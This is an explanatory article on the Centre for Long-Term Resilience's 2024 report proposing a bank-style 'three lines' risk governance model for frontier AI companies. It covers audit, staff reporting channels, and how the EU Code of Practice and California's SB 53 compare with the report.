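# CLTR's "Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies" (2024)

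## The report, its authors and the problem it addresses

*Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* is a policy report by Ben Robinson and James Ginns. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, published it in July 2024. Robinson and Ginns argue that frontier AI companies, which develop general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, should manage risk as banking and other high-risk industries do. Some people in the company would be responsible for each risk, others would challenge them, and auditors independent of both groups would check that the arrangement works. The report also sets out how governments could make this a legal requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of advanced AI, cites both this report and a follow-up that CLTR published in 2025.

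CLTR is a think tank that works on extreme risks, which its *About* page defines as high-impact threats with global reach, such as engineered pandemics and the handover of important decisions to AI. It says it draws inspiration from private-sector risk management, the academic study of existential risk and some ideas from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort does the most good.

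Ginns had practised that kind of risk management himself as Chief Risk Officer of the airline Cathay Pacific, before CLTR appointed him Head of Risk Management Policy. A chief risk officer leads the staff who check how other managers handle risk, and reports on it to senior management and the board. According to CLTR's *Ben Robinson* page, Robinson was its AI Policy Manager and had spent four years at the consultancy Deloitte, most recently in its Trustworthy AI team. Neither biography lists a job at an AI developer, so the two brought the method in from outside, and readers may fairly ask how well it fits a company built around research.

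The report seems to have begun as advice to the British government. CLTR's *Our Work* update for March to May 2024 describes a completed policy brief on risk governance for frontier AI developers, written for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. The brief was meant to inform future regulation of how AI companies manage risk and to improve practice inside the companies. CLTR was then making final edits and promised to publish soon. The July report covers the same subject and addresses the same two audiences, government and AI companies.

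The report's timing was related to legislation. In February 2024 the UK government published its first official update on AI regulation since its 2023 White Paper, and accepted that the most capable systems would need binding rules at some point. Writing for CLTR, Whittlestone, Shaffer Shane and Robinson welcomed this in the post *The UK is heading in the right direction on AI regulation*, but thought the government was moving too slowly. One of their eight recommendations was that ministers should set out good practice for AI developers themselves, rather than asking the companies to define it, as they had tended to do. They wanted this guidance to cover corporate governance, so that somebody in each company would be accountable for following it, and later to become law. Five months after the post, *Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies*, by Robinson and Ginns, offered a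 version of that guidance.

CLTR had been helping to argue for legislation on frontier models since late 2022, and Jess Whittlestone, its Head of AI Policy, was spending one day a week on secondment at DSIT. The report is both expert advice and advocacy for a policy that CLTR already favoured.

### Tests with no structure around them

In 2024, AI companies were already taking steps to manage risk. They ran model evaluations, which test what a model can do, including whether it has capabilities its developer does not want it to have. The UK Government's 2023 document *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine safety processes for such companies, including evaluations and "responsible capability scaling". In the latter, a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific precautions at each, and is prepared to pause development or deployment if those precautions are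 not in place.

Companies had begun to write commitments of this kind into safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The research nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to produce frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the best-known early examples. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), but most did so after CLTR's report came out.

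In a post titled *GPT-4o*, Pascal asked OpenAI's chatbot GPT-4o for the report's key messages. According to its summary, Robinson and Ginns considered evaluations and safety frameworks real advances but still judged the companies' risk management ad hoc and fragmented. Those adjectives may be the chatbot's. The companies, also according to the summary, lacked the risk governance that would connect these separate practices and give them common rules.

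Risk governance is the structure, policies and processes an organisation uses to decide who owns, checks and reports on its risks. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats it as one of four components of risk management. The other three (risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment) deal with the risks themselves, while governance covers who handles those risks and what each person may decide.

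Better tests of a model would not fix flaws in how a company handles the results. Suppose a company tests whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the model gives usable guidance in 12 attempts out of 100. Someone still has to decide whether 12 is too many. If that person is the head of the product team, and her bonus depends on the launch date, she may make a bad decision even if the test was excellent. A researcher on the testing team may suspect that the prompts were too gentle and that the true figure is 40, but have nobody to tell except the manager who wants to release the model. The board may not hear about the result until after the release, if at all.

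A safety framework solves only part of the problem. If the company had written down beforehand that any risk above 5 in 100 means no release, the head of product would have less room to argue. But somebody must still judge whether the test was fair, whether a new precaution brings the risk back under the limit, and whether the limit was right in the first place. If the people who want the release make all those judgements, the company has no independent check on them. Somebody must also be responsible for risks that the framework doesn't name. Jonas Schuett, a researcher who took up the same problem two years before CLTR, started from the difficulty that it is often unclear who in an AI company is responsible for risk management. The engineers, the lawyers and the governance team might each assume that one of the others is.

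### The three lines model

Robinson and Ginns recommend the three lines model, which many practitioners still call the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business and therefore own the risks it creates. The second line advises and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether risk management works. Banks are the model's best-known users. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) traces a similar scheme to a 1999 document from the Basel Committee, the international body of banking supervisors. He finds the first explicit mentions around 2003, including one in a report by the UK's financial regulator. The model became really popular only after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, which risk management failures had helped cause. Supervisors then began to recommend it. In a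 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had adopted the model. Among financial institutions, the figure was 96%.

These numbers do not show that the three lines model reduces risk. Schuett looked for good studies of whether it does and found none. The evidence he found concerned only internal audit. In one survey of 37 audit heads at German multinationals, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. He treats the scandals and crises that the model failed to prevent as weak evidence against it, because the firms involved may have applied it badly, and its popularity as weak evidence in its favour, because firms may keep it out of habit. The experience of finance does show that large companies can run such a structure and that regulators know how to ask for one,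 but not whether a company has fewer disasters with three lines than it would have without them.

### From the British state to the AI company

CLTR's interest in the model came through government. In 2021 the philosopher Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed that the British state use it to manage its own risks. The country was in the middle of the Covid-19 pandemic, and official planning had not done well. *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021) includes an annex of research by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon, who pointed out that the most recent National Risk Register had put the toll from emerging infectious diseases at up to 100 deaths. The government's plan for pandemic influenza contained no provision for a lockdown. They also found no set process, body of expertise or oversight mechanism to ensure that departments' risk plans were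 adequate. Robinson and Ginns later made much the same complaint about AI companies, which had plans but had made nobody responsible for checking them.

Ord's first line would be eight risk ownership units of two to six civil servants each, placed inside departments. One unit would deal with AI, which he considered the largest source of existential risk, with about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe within a century. The second line would be a government chief risk officer with a supporting office and the power to assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account. The third would be a National Extreme Risks Institute, legally independent and outside government, with 13 staff to audit and advise. He estimated that the scheme would cost £8.26 million a year, about half of it for the three lines and the rest for the first changes the chief risk officer would make.

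Ord had personal links to CLTR. He wrote a report with Angus Mercer, CLTR's co-founder and chief executive, Whittlestone and several others, according to Mercer's page on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. CLTR continued to promote the same idea. In a February 2024 post, it asked the government to show where its various AI bodies sat on a three lines model, with clear separation between ownership of AI risk, oversight and audit. That spring its staff briefed the Labour Party, then in opposition, on a similar structure for the whole of government. In a March piece for the New Statesman, *How to turn the UK into “resilient Britain”*, Ginns urged central government to follow the lead of big business on risk.

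That advice is slightly at odds with the July report, because some of the world's biggest businesses were building frontier AI and did not appear to use the model that CLTR was recommending to ministers. In 2022, Schuett found no mention of the three lines in the big technology companies' filings to the US financial regulator or in their other publications, though all of them seemed to have an internal audit function. He also found no public signs of the model at smaller laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind. Filings include only what a company chooses or has to disclose, and a company can govern risk well under another scheme, but his search independently supports the diagnosis that CLTR published two years later.

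Schuett's paper is the report's other forerunner. He wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and the journal *AI & Society* accepted the 2023 version in October of that year. He now publishes as Jonas Freund and, according to GovAI's *Jonas Freund* page, leads its Risk Management Team. In the paper, he distinguished his work from Ord's, which concerned governments, and asked how companies could put the three lines in place and how far doing so would reduce risks from AI. Earlier suggestions that AI companies might use the model were only a few lines or a short section long, while Schuett drew up a sample organisation chart.

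He also focused on harm to individuals and society, and set aside most risks to the company itself, such as lawsuits and a damaged reputation. A bank's three lines, by contrast, mainly protect the bank, and depositors benefit because they lose their money if it fails. An AI company's interests and the public's can differ. Someone who misuses a model may do great damage that nobody traces back to the developer, and a chief risk officer who protects only the company has little reason to worry about that case. For the three lines to protect the public, the company has to count harm to the public among its own risks.

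Ord proposed the model for government, whereas the 2024 report applies it to companies, the kind of organisation in which it developed. Ord noted that corporate risk officers draw much of their authority from reporting both to the chief executive and to the chair of a board committee. Because a government has no such board, he suggested a special oversight committee chaired by the head of the new institute. An AI company already has a chief executive and a board, so the model needs less adaptation there.

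Most of what the report adds to Schuett falls outside the three lines. According to GPT-4o's summary, Robinson and Ginns want an outside body to audit each company's risk management every year, and they want the company to publish a yearly resilience statement on how well that management works. They also ask for a protected channel through which staff can raise concerns. They say governments could require all of this by law, along with a central risk office and an internal audit function, but companies could start sooner by experimenting with the three lines and sharing what they learn. The voluntary approach is probably the better supported half of the advice, because little had been measured and a few honest trials would produce evidence about AI companies, while a legal duty in 2024 would have rested almost entirely on the analogy with banks.

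## How the three lines would work inside an AI company

A company adopting the three lines would first have to decide which staff belong in each. According to the summary Pascal obtained from GPT-4o, Robinson and Ginns assign the first line to the business and delivery teams and the second to a central team under a chief risk officer. Most of the finer detail comes from Schuett, who in 2022 matched each duty to particular jobs in an AI company.

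### The risk appetite statement

All of these people need to know how much risk the company will accept. Robinson and Ginns want companies to write this down for each kind of risk in a risk appetite statement. The company would base the statement on a thorough assessment of its risks, and the top of the organisation, normally the board, would approve it. Staff who know the AI models would describe what could go wrong and how likely it is, the board would decide what to accept, and teams would work within the limits it set.

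A limit is useful only if people can tell when the company has crossed it. Unlike "we have a low appetite for catastrophic misuse", a limit such as "our safeguard against requests for help with biological weapons may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts" can be tested, although it doesn't specify how skilled the attackers are or how many there will be. The number may also be partly a guess. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers have little historical data on these risks and often have to rely on forecasts.

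### Research and product teams

The people whose decisions create a risk own it. Schuett would start with the manager of an individual AI product in a big technology company, or the senior researcher who leads a project in a smaller laboratory. Above them are the managers of whole product or research areas, and above those is a single executive, such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. He advises against splitting the executive's role between two people because that dilutes responsibility.

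These teams look for what could go wrong, for instance by searching databases of past incidents or playing out scenarios. They estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and try to reduce it. They might train the AI model further on selected data, or let customers use it only through an interface the company controls. They produce a plan for the AI model and a list of the remaining risks, which goes to the board.

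The same people usually want the release, so they may play down a worrying test result without noticing. Robinson and Ginns propose workshops and training to strengthen risk ownership in these teams. Training can help, but it will do less for a manager whose bonus depends on ignoring a risk than for one who has not thought about it.

### The chief risk officer's team

The central risk team has to help the risk owners and also challenge their assessments. It drafts policies and templates, trains staff and supplies legal or technical expertise that the product teams lack. It also tracks measures such as the number of incidents or the share of staff trained. These figures are easy to collect, but the team can learn little from them about whether a new AI model is dangerous, so it needs the test results as well. The chief risk officer answers for the whole process and reports to the chief executive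 and the board.

Most big technology companies already have a risk management team, but it deals mainly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits. Schuett would widen that team's job rather than set up a separate one for AI, since two teams might each leave a problem to the other. Smaller laboratories would have to create a team or give the task to somebody. He would generally not give the task to the existing safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Safety researchers often know the dangers best, but they also build many of the safeguards and would be checking their own work.

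A central risk team can fail because it depends on the product teams for information, and may not realise that it sees only what they choose to show it. It can also be overruled when it is right. In the three lines model it advises and challenges, but management decides, so an executive can release an AI model despite the team's objections. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the nonprofit Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to stop letting its leadership override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and urged Google DeepMind to establish an executive risk officer and independent audit.

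### Internal audit

The head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive, reports to the board, typically through an audit committee made up mainly of directors with no management job. Those directors work part-time and rely on information from the executives, who may tell them what they think the directors want to hear. The chief audit executive tells the board how far to trust the chief risk officer's report on the size of the risks.

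Auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Schuett would have them check whether the company tests for the right capabilities, whether the people interpreting the results are biased, and whether the company follows its own safety framework. The last check matters most when the framework might require a pause, because a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to judge the safeguards adequate. Staff could also bring concerns to the auditors in confidence. The auditors would report their findings to the board but would not decide on releases.

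Schuett left open how a company would set up an internal audit team. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into choices about what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they conduct audits and what information they may access.

Auditors can examine the AI model itself, the systems around it, or the company's governance. Auditing the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it costs the most, and its findings go out of date quickly as people discover new ways around the safeguards. Audits of the surrounding systems look at things like the controls on who can reach the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or the monitoring that should detect misuse. Governance audits look at matters such as who may approve a release and whether the board hears about it. They are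 cheap and their findings last, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Employees know how the company works and can examine its secrets without taking them elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own company impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company would have to share very sensitive information with it, and the firm may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the company consultancy.

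Auditors' access is harder to settle. Professional standards expect auditors to see everything they need, which at an AI company could include model weights that a thief could use to cause a catastrophe. The paper recommends graded access and cites a precedent in which OpenAI allowed Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, to inspect the internal reasoning of its models o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company won't show its auditors technical evidence even on such terms, the auditors should tell the board that they can give only limited assurance.

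### The board

The board gets both reports. Unlike the chief risk officer and the auditors, it can change the risk appetite, block a plan or replace the chief executive. Schuett wants the chief risk officer to report to a board risk committee. According to Pascal's GPT-4o summary, Robinson and Ginns also ask for risk reporting to the board, but the summary doesn't include a board risk committee. CLTR asked for one in its 2025 follow-up.

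Better information will not help a board that cannot act on it. In 2023, members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information from them. They then had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry. Schuett uses the episode to show how much depends on what a board knows, but admits that nobody can tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. The episode also suggests that a board may have the formal power to remove a chief executive and still be unable to make the decision last.

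### Starting small

Robinson and Ginns suggest that companies begin by discussing internally what good risk management would add, with backing from senior executives and board members. Workshops, training and contact with risk and audit specialists would follow for the research, product and engineering teams. The effort would also include trials of the three lines.

Starting with the risk owners makes sense, because a product manager who doesn't accept responsibility for a risk will treat the chief risk officer's questions as obstruction. But a company may be tempted to stop there, since workshops are cheap and offend nobody, while an auditor who reports directly to the board is expensive and can make people uncomfortable. The company would learn more by putting one planned release through all three lines.

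### An invented example: three failures in a thousand

Suppose that, under a company's risk appetite statement, the safeguard that blocks requests for help with biological weapons may fail in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts. In pre-release tests, it fails in 3 of 1,000. The product team has already announced a launch date and wants to ship.

The head of product owns the risk, so she has to account for the result. She argues that it was bad luck, and she may be right. A safeguard with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail three or more times in about 8% of tests of that size. She proposes to launch on schedule and improve the safeguard in the next update.

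The chief risk officer asks for a bigger test. In 10,000 new attempts the safeguard fails 29 times, but the limit allows about 10, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. If people made 100,000 attempts in a year, about 290 would succeed instead of the 100 the board accepted. The officer tells the head of product that she can fix the safeguard, restrict the launch to customers the company has vetted, or ask the board for an exception. She chooses the fix. Her engineers adjust the safeguard, the testers run the 10,000 attempts again, and it fails 9 times.

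The company now appears to be within its limit. But internal audit reviewed the testing methods a few months earlier and warned the board that the testers reused the same prompts and that the engineers could see them. The engineers may have tuned the safeguard to those prompts. The board asks for new prompts, and the safeguard fails in 40 of 10,000 attempts. The directors can delay the launch, restrict it, or accept a failure rate four times their limit. They delay it by five weeks.

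Without internal audit, the company would have launched based on those 9 failures, and everyone, including the chief risk officer, would have believed it was within the limit. Without the central risk team either, the head of product would have judged her own argument about bad luck. The board might have read that the safeguard blocked 99.7% of attempts, which is accurate and sounds excellent. Even with all three lines in place, the directors could have voted to launch, but they would have known what risk they were accepting and left a record of it.

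### Objections and replies

The summary of Robinson and Ginns's report includes no objections to the three lines. Schuett raises most of the objections below, some of which he takes from critics of the model in banking. The replies come from Schuett or from Gomez and colleagues unless otherwise stated.

A five-week delay matters to a company in a race. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and further development before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. He replies that haste is expensive too, pointing out that Alphabet lost 9% of its market value, or $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors saw those mistakes at once and knew which company was responsible, which is often not true when somebody misuses an AI model. A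 better reply is that much of the auditors' work need not delay a release. Gomez and colleagues expect audits of the AI model to cause the most delay, and audits of governance very little.

AI companies also change faster than auditors usually work. Companies in most industries audit their riskiest areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI releases come roughly every 110 days, so an AI company on that schedule would put out about three between audits. They would keep yearly audits for governance, which changes slowly, and return more often to an AI model after an incident or an unexpected jump in its capabilities. Automated checks could run continuously on things like access controls. They also suggest rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for surprises, but even those would take between a third and a half of the time between releases. Since auditors cannot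 realistically examine every launch, they can instead examine how the company approves launches, as they did in the invented example.

Management may also capture the auditors, since executives often find informal ways to influence them. In other industries, internal auditors have a reputation for intervening too late and siding with management. Schuett proposes adding outside auditors and independent red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Gomez and colleagues would also make staff wait before auditing controls they helped design. Both measures would help, but a reporting line to the board offers little protection if the chief executive hires the chief audit executive and sets their pay.

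Few people know both auditing and AI. Schuett suggests both training auditors in AI and training AI governance specialists in auditing, since neither approach is clearly better. Companies could also outsource internal audit at first. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Auditors already know how to examine access controls and incident response, because other companies have them too. The shortage is of people who can judge a test for dangerous capabilities, and AI companies want to hire the same people to run the tests.

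The history of banking is a more serious problem, because banks with risk officers and auditors still failed in 2008. Arndorfer and Minto, whose 2015 critique Schuett summarises, found that banks had rewarded risk-takers for profit and that the staff meant to challenge them were often too close to them or lacked the skill. The quality of internal audit depended on the individuals doing it. Other critics add that several layers of checking can make everybody feel safe while nobody is really in charge. Schuett replies that these are reasons to apply the model properly, and that its supporters have improved it since. This is partly fair, but an AI company could easily have the same faults, and it will probably fail in the same way if it copies a bank's organisation chart without changing what people earn for a launch.

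Nobody has shown that the three lines reduce harm, either. Schuett says this is partly because researchers cannot assign companies to structures at random, and partly because companies set up the three lines too differently to compare easily. One study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark linked closer adherence to the practices of the first two lines with better financial performance, but profitable companies are not necessarily safe. Several studies of internal audit alone have linked it to stronger internal controls and less fraud. Schuett concludes that AI companies should ask how to make the three lines effective, not whether they are effective in general. That is sensible advice for a manager, who can drop whatever fails, but of little use to a legislator. Both would learn more from voluntary trials if companies published how often a challenge from the risk officer or the auditors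 changed a decision to release.

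## External audit, yearly statements, staff reporting and the law

A board learns through the three lines how well its company manages risk, but outsiders learn only what management decides to share. According to the GPT-4o summary that Pascal obtained, Robinson and Ginns would add a yearly external audit, a yearly resilience statement and a protected channel for staff concerns. The audit and statement would help outsiders judge the company. The channel would let staff report bad news without relying on managers who might prefer to withhold it.

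### External audit

The external audit would cover the company's risk management process rather than test its AI models. An outside laboratory may show that a model helps novices with dangerous biology but never find out what the company did with the result. External auditors would ask who in the company saw the result, whether the chief risk officer objected to the release, and whether the board heard about the objection.

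In the hypothetical launch described earlier, if the chief executive had persuaded the internal auditors to drop their warning about reused prompts, external auditors might have been the first to raise the problem. But a yearly audit could easily have come months after the launch, so it would mostly help with the next launch.

A board can act on a full audit report, and a regulator can compare reports from several companies. The public would probably get only a short opinion, because a full report could show attackers where the safeguards are weak. Readers can tell from a short opinion that an audit took place, but not how thorough it was.

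Auditors who only check for a risk appetite statement, minutes of risk meetings and a signature on each release will approve a company with tidy records even if its tests are worthless. They are harder to fool if they pick a few past releases themselves and trace each one from the test results to the launch decision. If the company chooses and pays its auditors, it can also replace a strict firm with a lenient one. A regulator could limit this by approving the auditors or restricting how often a company may change them.

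### The resilience statement

The company would write its own resilience statement each year to demonstrate that its risk management works. In the legal version of the proposal, companies would have to submit the statement. If they also published it, customers, investors and researchers could compare one year with the next.

The UK government had planned to require resilience statements from very large companies in general, but withdrew the draft regulations in October 2023 after companies objected to the extra reporting.

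A useful statement would include facts that a company might prefer to leave out, such as how often a model exceeded a limit before release, how many exceptions the board granted, and which audit findings managers had not yet addressed. A company could nominally meet the requirement by writing that it maintains robust processes and improves them continuously, but almost any company can say that. Numbers can also mislead, because a company that reports no breaches may have good safeguards, loose limits or poor tests. Readers would have more reason to believe the statement if the external auditors checked it against the company's records, as financial auditors check accounts.

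### Staff reporting and risk culture

Employees often know about a problem before any auditor does. Robinson and Ginns want a "speak up" channel in which someone outside the chain of command reviews an employee's concern, and her manager cannot close the matter without the board knowing.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, listed eight kinds of recipient for whistleblowing reports, including a board committee, the legal department, human resources, an independent third party and a regulator. The legal department is a poor choice as the only recipient, because its job is to protect the company. The survey also asked whether policies covered former employees, contractors, academic partners and suppliers with access to company systems, all of whom may see things that permanent staff miss.

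Robinson and Ginns recommend regular surveys as part of a healthy risk culture. One reason for them is that if nobody writes to a reporting inbox, the board can't tell whether staff have no concerns or don't trust the channel. Robinson and Ginns also advise leaders to set the tone, teams to work across departments, and the company to keep learning and talk to outsiders. They also want psychological safety, which means that people can disagree or admit a mistake without fear of punishment.

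The paper's advice on staff reporting is sensible but vague, and a company can satisfy most of it by giving a speech and surveying staff. Even an honest survey can hide a problem within one team. If 950 of 1,000 employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, the company can report 95%, even if the other 50 are the whole team that tests for dangerous capabilities. The board should see results for each team, provided the teams are large enough to keep the answers anonymous.

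### What governments would do

Robinson and Ginns ask governments to build consensus first by encouraging discussion in business and civil society, holding workshops and publishing papers. Governments would then require companies by law to have a risk management office, internal audit, yearly external audits, yearly resilience statements and protected channels for staff reporting.

The summary includes risk appetite statements only as advice to companies, which is odd because auditors need something to check against. If a company has no written limit on how often a safeguard may fail, auditors cannot find that it has exceeded one.

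### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can do so. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could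 start enforcing them.

Commitment 8 of the Code, on allocating responsibility for risk, is very close to the three lines model, though it doesn't use the name. It presumes that a company has allocated responsibility properly if, as appropriate for its risks, the company does the following:

- It gives oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- It makes senior executives, such as the head of research or head of product, own the risks their work creates.
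- It has at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who supports and monitors risk management and does not run research or product development.
- It assigns somebody, such as a chief audit executive, to tell the board or independent body whether all this is adequate, with support from internal audit "or equivalent".

A company may arrange things differently and still comply, but it loses the presumption.

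External audit gets weaker treatment, because Samwald and colleagues call for external assurance only "as appropriate", which they define as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The company makes that judgement first. The Code is firmer about outside testing of AI models, since a signatory that uses no outside evaluators has to justify this to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the rules. But those evaluators examine the model and may never see how the company decides what to do about their results. Gomez and colleagues point out that the Code places no direct obligations on external assurance providers.

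The Code's closest equivalent to a resilience statement is a yearly assessment of the company's safety framework. The company must assess whether the framework suits its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. It must also record any times it did not follow the framework, explain why, and plan remedies if this could happen again. This is more demanding than a general account of good practice. However, the Code requires companies to send the AI Office only the framework and its updates, and does not mention sending or publishing the assessment. The public gets summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

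The Code's measure on risk culture is probably the closest match to the 2024 report. The measure's examples of a healthy culture include leaders who set the tone, anonymous staff surveys, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against staff who tell the authorities about systemic risks. These are indicators, so a company doesn't have to show all of them, but EU whistleblower law applies separately.

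### California and other states

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts the main duties on developers that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

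These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how they approach internal governance and the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the law does not require a chief risk officer, internal audit or external audit. Each company largely writes the rules that the state enforces. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that new legislation increasingly relies on these documents for accountability. This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep them vague, so that the company has few promises it could break.

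SB 53 is much stronger on staff reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Staff can also report concerns to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

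The channel has two gaps compared with the 2024 proposal. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who finds a problem is not covered. The company also investigates complaints itself, with no independent reviewer. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish yearly anonymised information about the staff reports that reach the state, which will give outsiders a partial view.

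New York was still considering its own law when California passed one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in 2027.

| Request in the 2024 report | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management office | An executive outside research and product monitors risk | Company describes its internal governance; no specific office |
| Internal audit | Internal audit "or equivalent" reports to the board or an independent body | No duty |
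| Yearly external audit | External assurance "as appropriate"; no yearly duty | No duty; company describes its use of third parties |
| Resilience statement | Yearly assessment of the framework, with no duty to publish it | Yearly review of the published framework; no statement of how well it worked |
| Protected staff channel | An indicator of healthy culture | Anonymous channel for some staff, with quarterly reports to directors |

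### Influence, and the position in Britain

Neither the Code nor SB 53 credits Robinson and Ginns. Commitment 8 of the Code cites only the AI Act as its legal basis, and the opening findings of SB 53 credit a state working group on frontier models and the governor's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The Code resembles the CLTR report more closely than SB 53 does, but its drafters could have arrived at similar provisions from a banking manual. Its division of responsibilities also fits Schuett's 2022 organisation chart, and "tone from the top" is a stock phrase in corporate risk management. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites CLTR's report, but was published after both texts were final.

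CLTR prepared its original brief for the British government, but legislation has moved more slowly in Britain. In September 2025, CLTR published a report on emergency preparedness that referred to "the UK AI bill and beyond", so it was still looking ahead to a bill more than a year after the risk governance report. In March 2026, according to the copy of its web page in Longterm Wiki's *AI*, CLTR still listed support for the development of frontier AI regulation as current work. By then, the companies that Robinson and Ginns had in mind were dealing with EU and California rules.

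### The case for and against legal duties

A company that hires auditors and delays launches bears the cost alone, while a rival that does neither reaches the market first. A law would impose the same cost on both. It would also be harder to abandon than a voluntary commitment, which a company can drop when it becomes expensive, and that may be just when the public needs it. OpenAI, one of the companies concerned, accepts the principle in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately determine safeguards and accountability. OpenAI has an obvious interest in shaping rules it will have to follow, but having published this, it can hardly claim that its governance is a private matter.

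Cost is the easiest objection to answer. SB 53 applies its main duties only to companies with large revenues, and the Code lets smaller ones give oversight to a single board member. An audit team is a modest expense for a company with $500 million in revenue. Staffing the team is harder because qualified people are scarce, and a law that made every company hire them at once would worsen the shortage.

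Box-ticking is a more serious problem. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a draft for a hypothetical developer, based on the Code and SB 53, with sections on responsibilities and risk culture. It will help companies that want to comply in earnest, but also those that just want a document to show the regulator. Lawmakers can make empty compliance riskier. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so a dishonest resilience statement could be illegal in California even though the state does not require one. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company with these duties, and some would rather pay that than delay a launch.

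Governments might also lock in practices too early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), by researchers at Oxford, MIT, Stanford and elsewhere, identifies questions the field has not settled. A law that prescribed today's tests could keep companies using them after better ones arrive. Legislators can avoid some of this problem by requiring an independent check without specifying which tests to use. SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

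External audit is harder to legislate for, because auditors need standards to audit against and access to the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for listing obligations, including third-party audits, that actually form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. Robinson and Ginns partly anticipate this problem by putting consensus before legislation, though workshops and papers alone will not produce enough auditors.

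RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* finds that frontier developers could already maintain separate risk functions and formal routes for escalating concerns. Legislators could also act now to require staff reporting channels and ban misleading statements, since neither measure requires agreement on how to test an AI model. A yearly external audit is worth requiring once auditors have standards and access, but requiring it sooner would probably produce tidy records and little else.

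## What AI companies have adopted

*Transforming risk governance at frontier AI companies* drew little public reaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites it, but no frontier AI company or government appears to have responded to it publicly. It is hard to tell whether Robinson and Ginns influenced any later decision by a company to appoint a risk officer or hire an outside reviewer.

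In February 2025, CLTR published a follow-up by Robinson, Ginns, Malcolm Murray and Marta Krzeminska. It proposed a minimum set of governance components for companies' safety frameworks, including a board risk committee. In the 2024 report, CLTR had asked companies to reorganise themselves, which outsiders cannot easily check. The change of focus was shrewd because companies publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can check whether they include a risk officer or an auditor.

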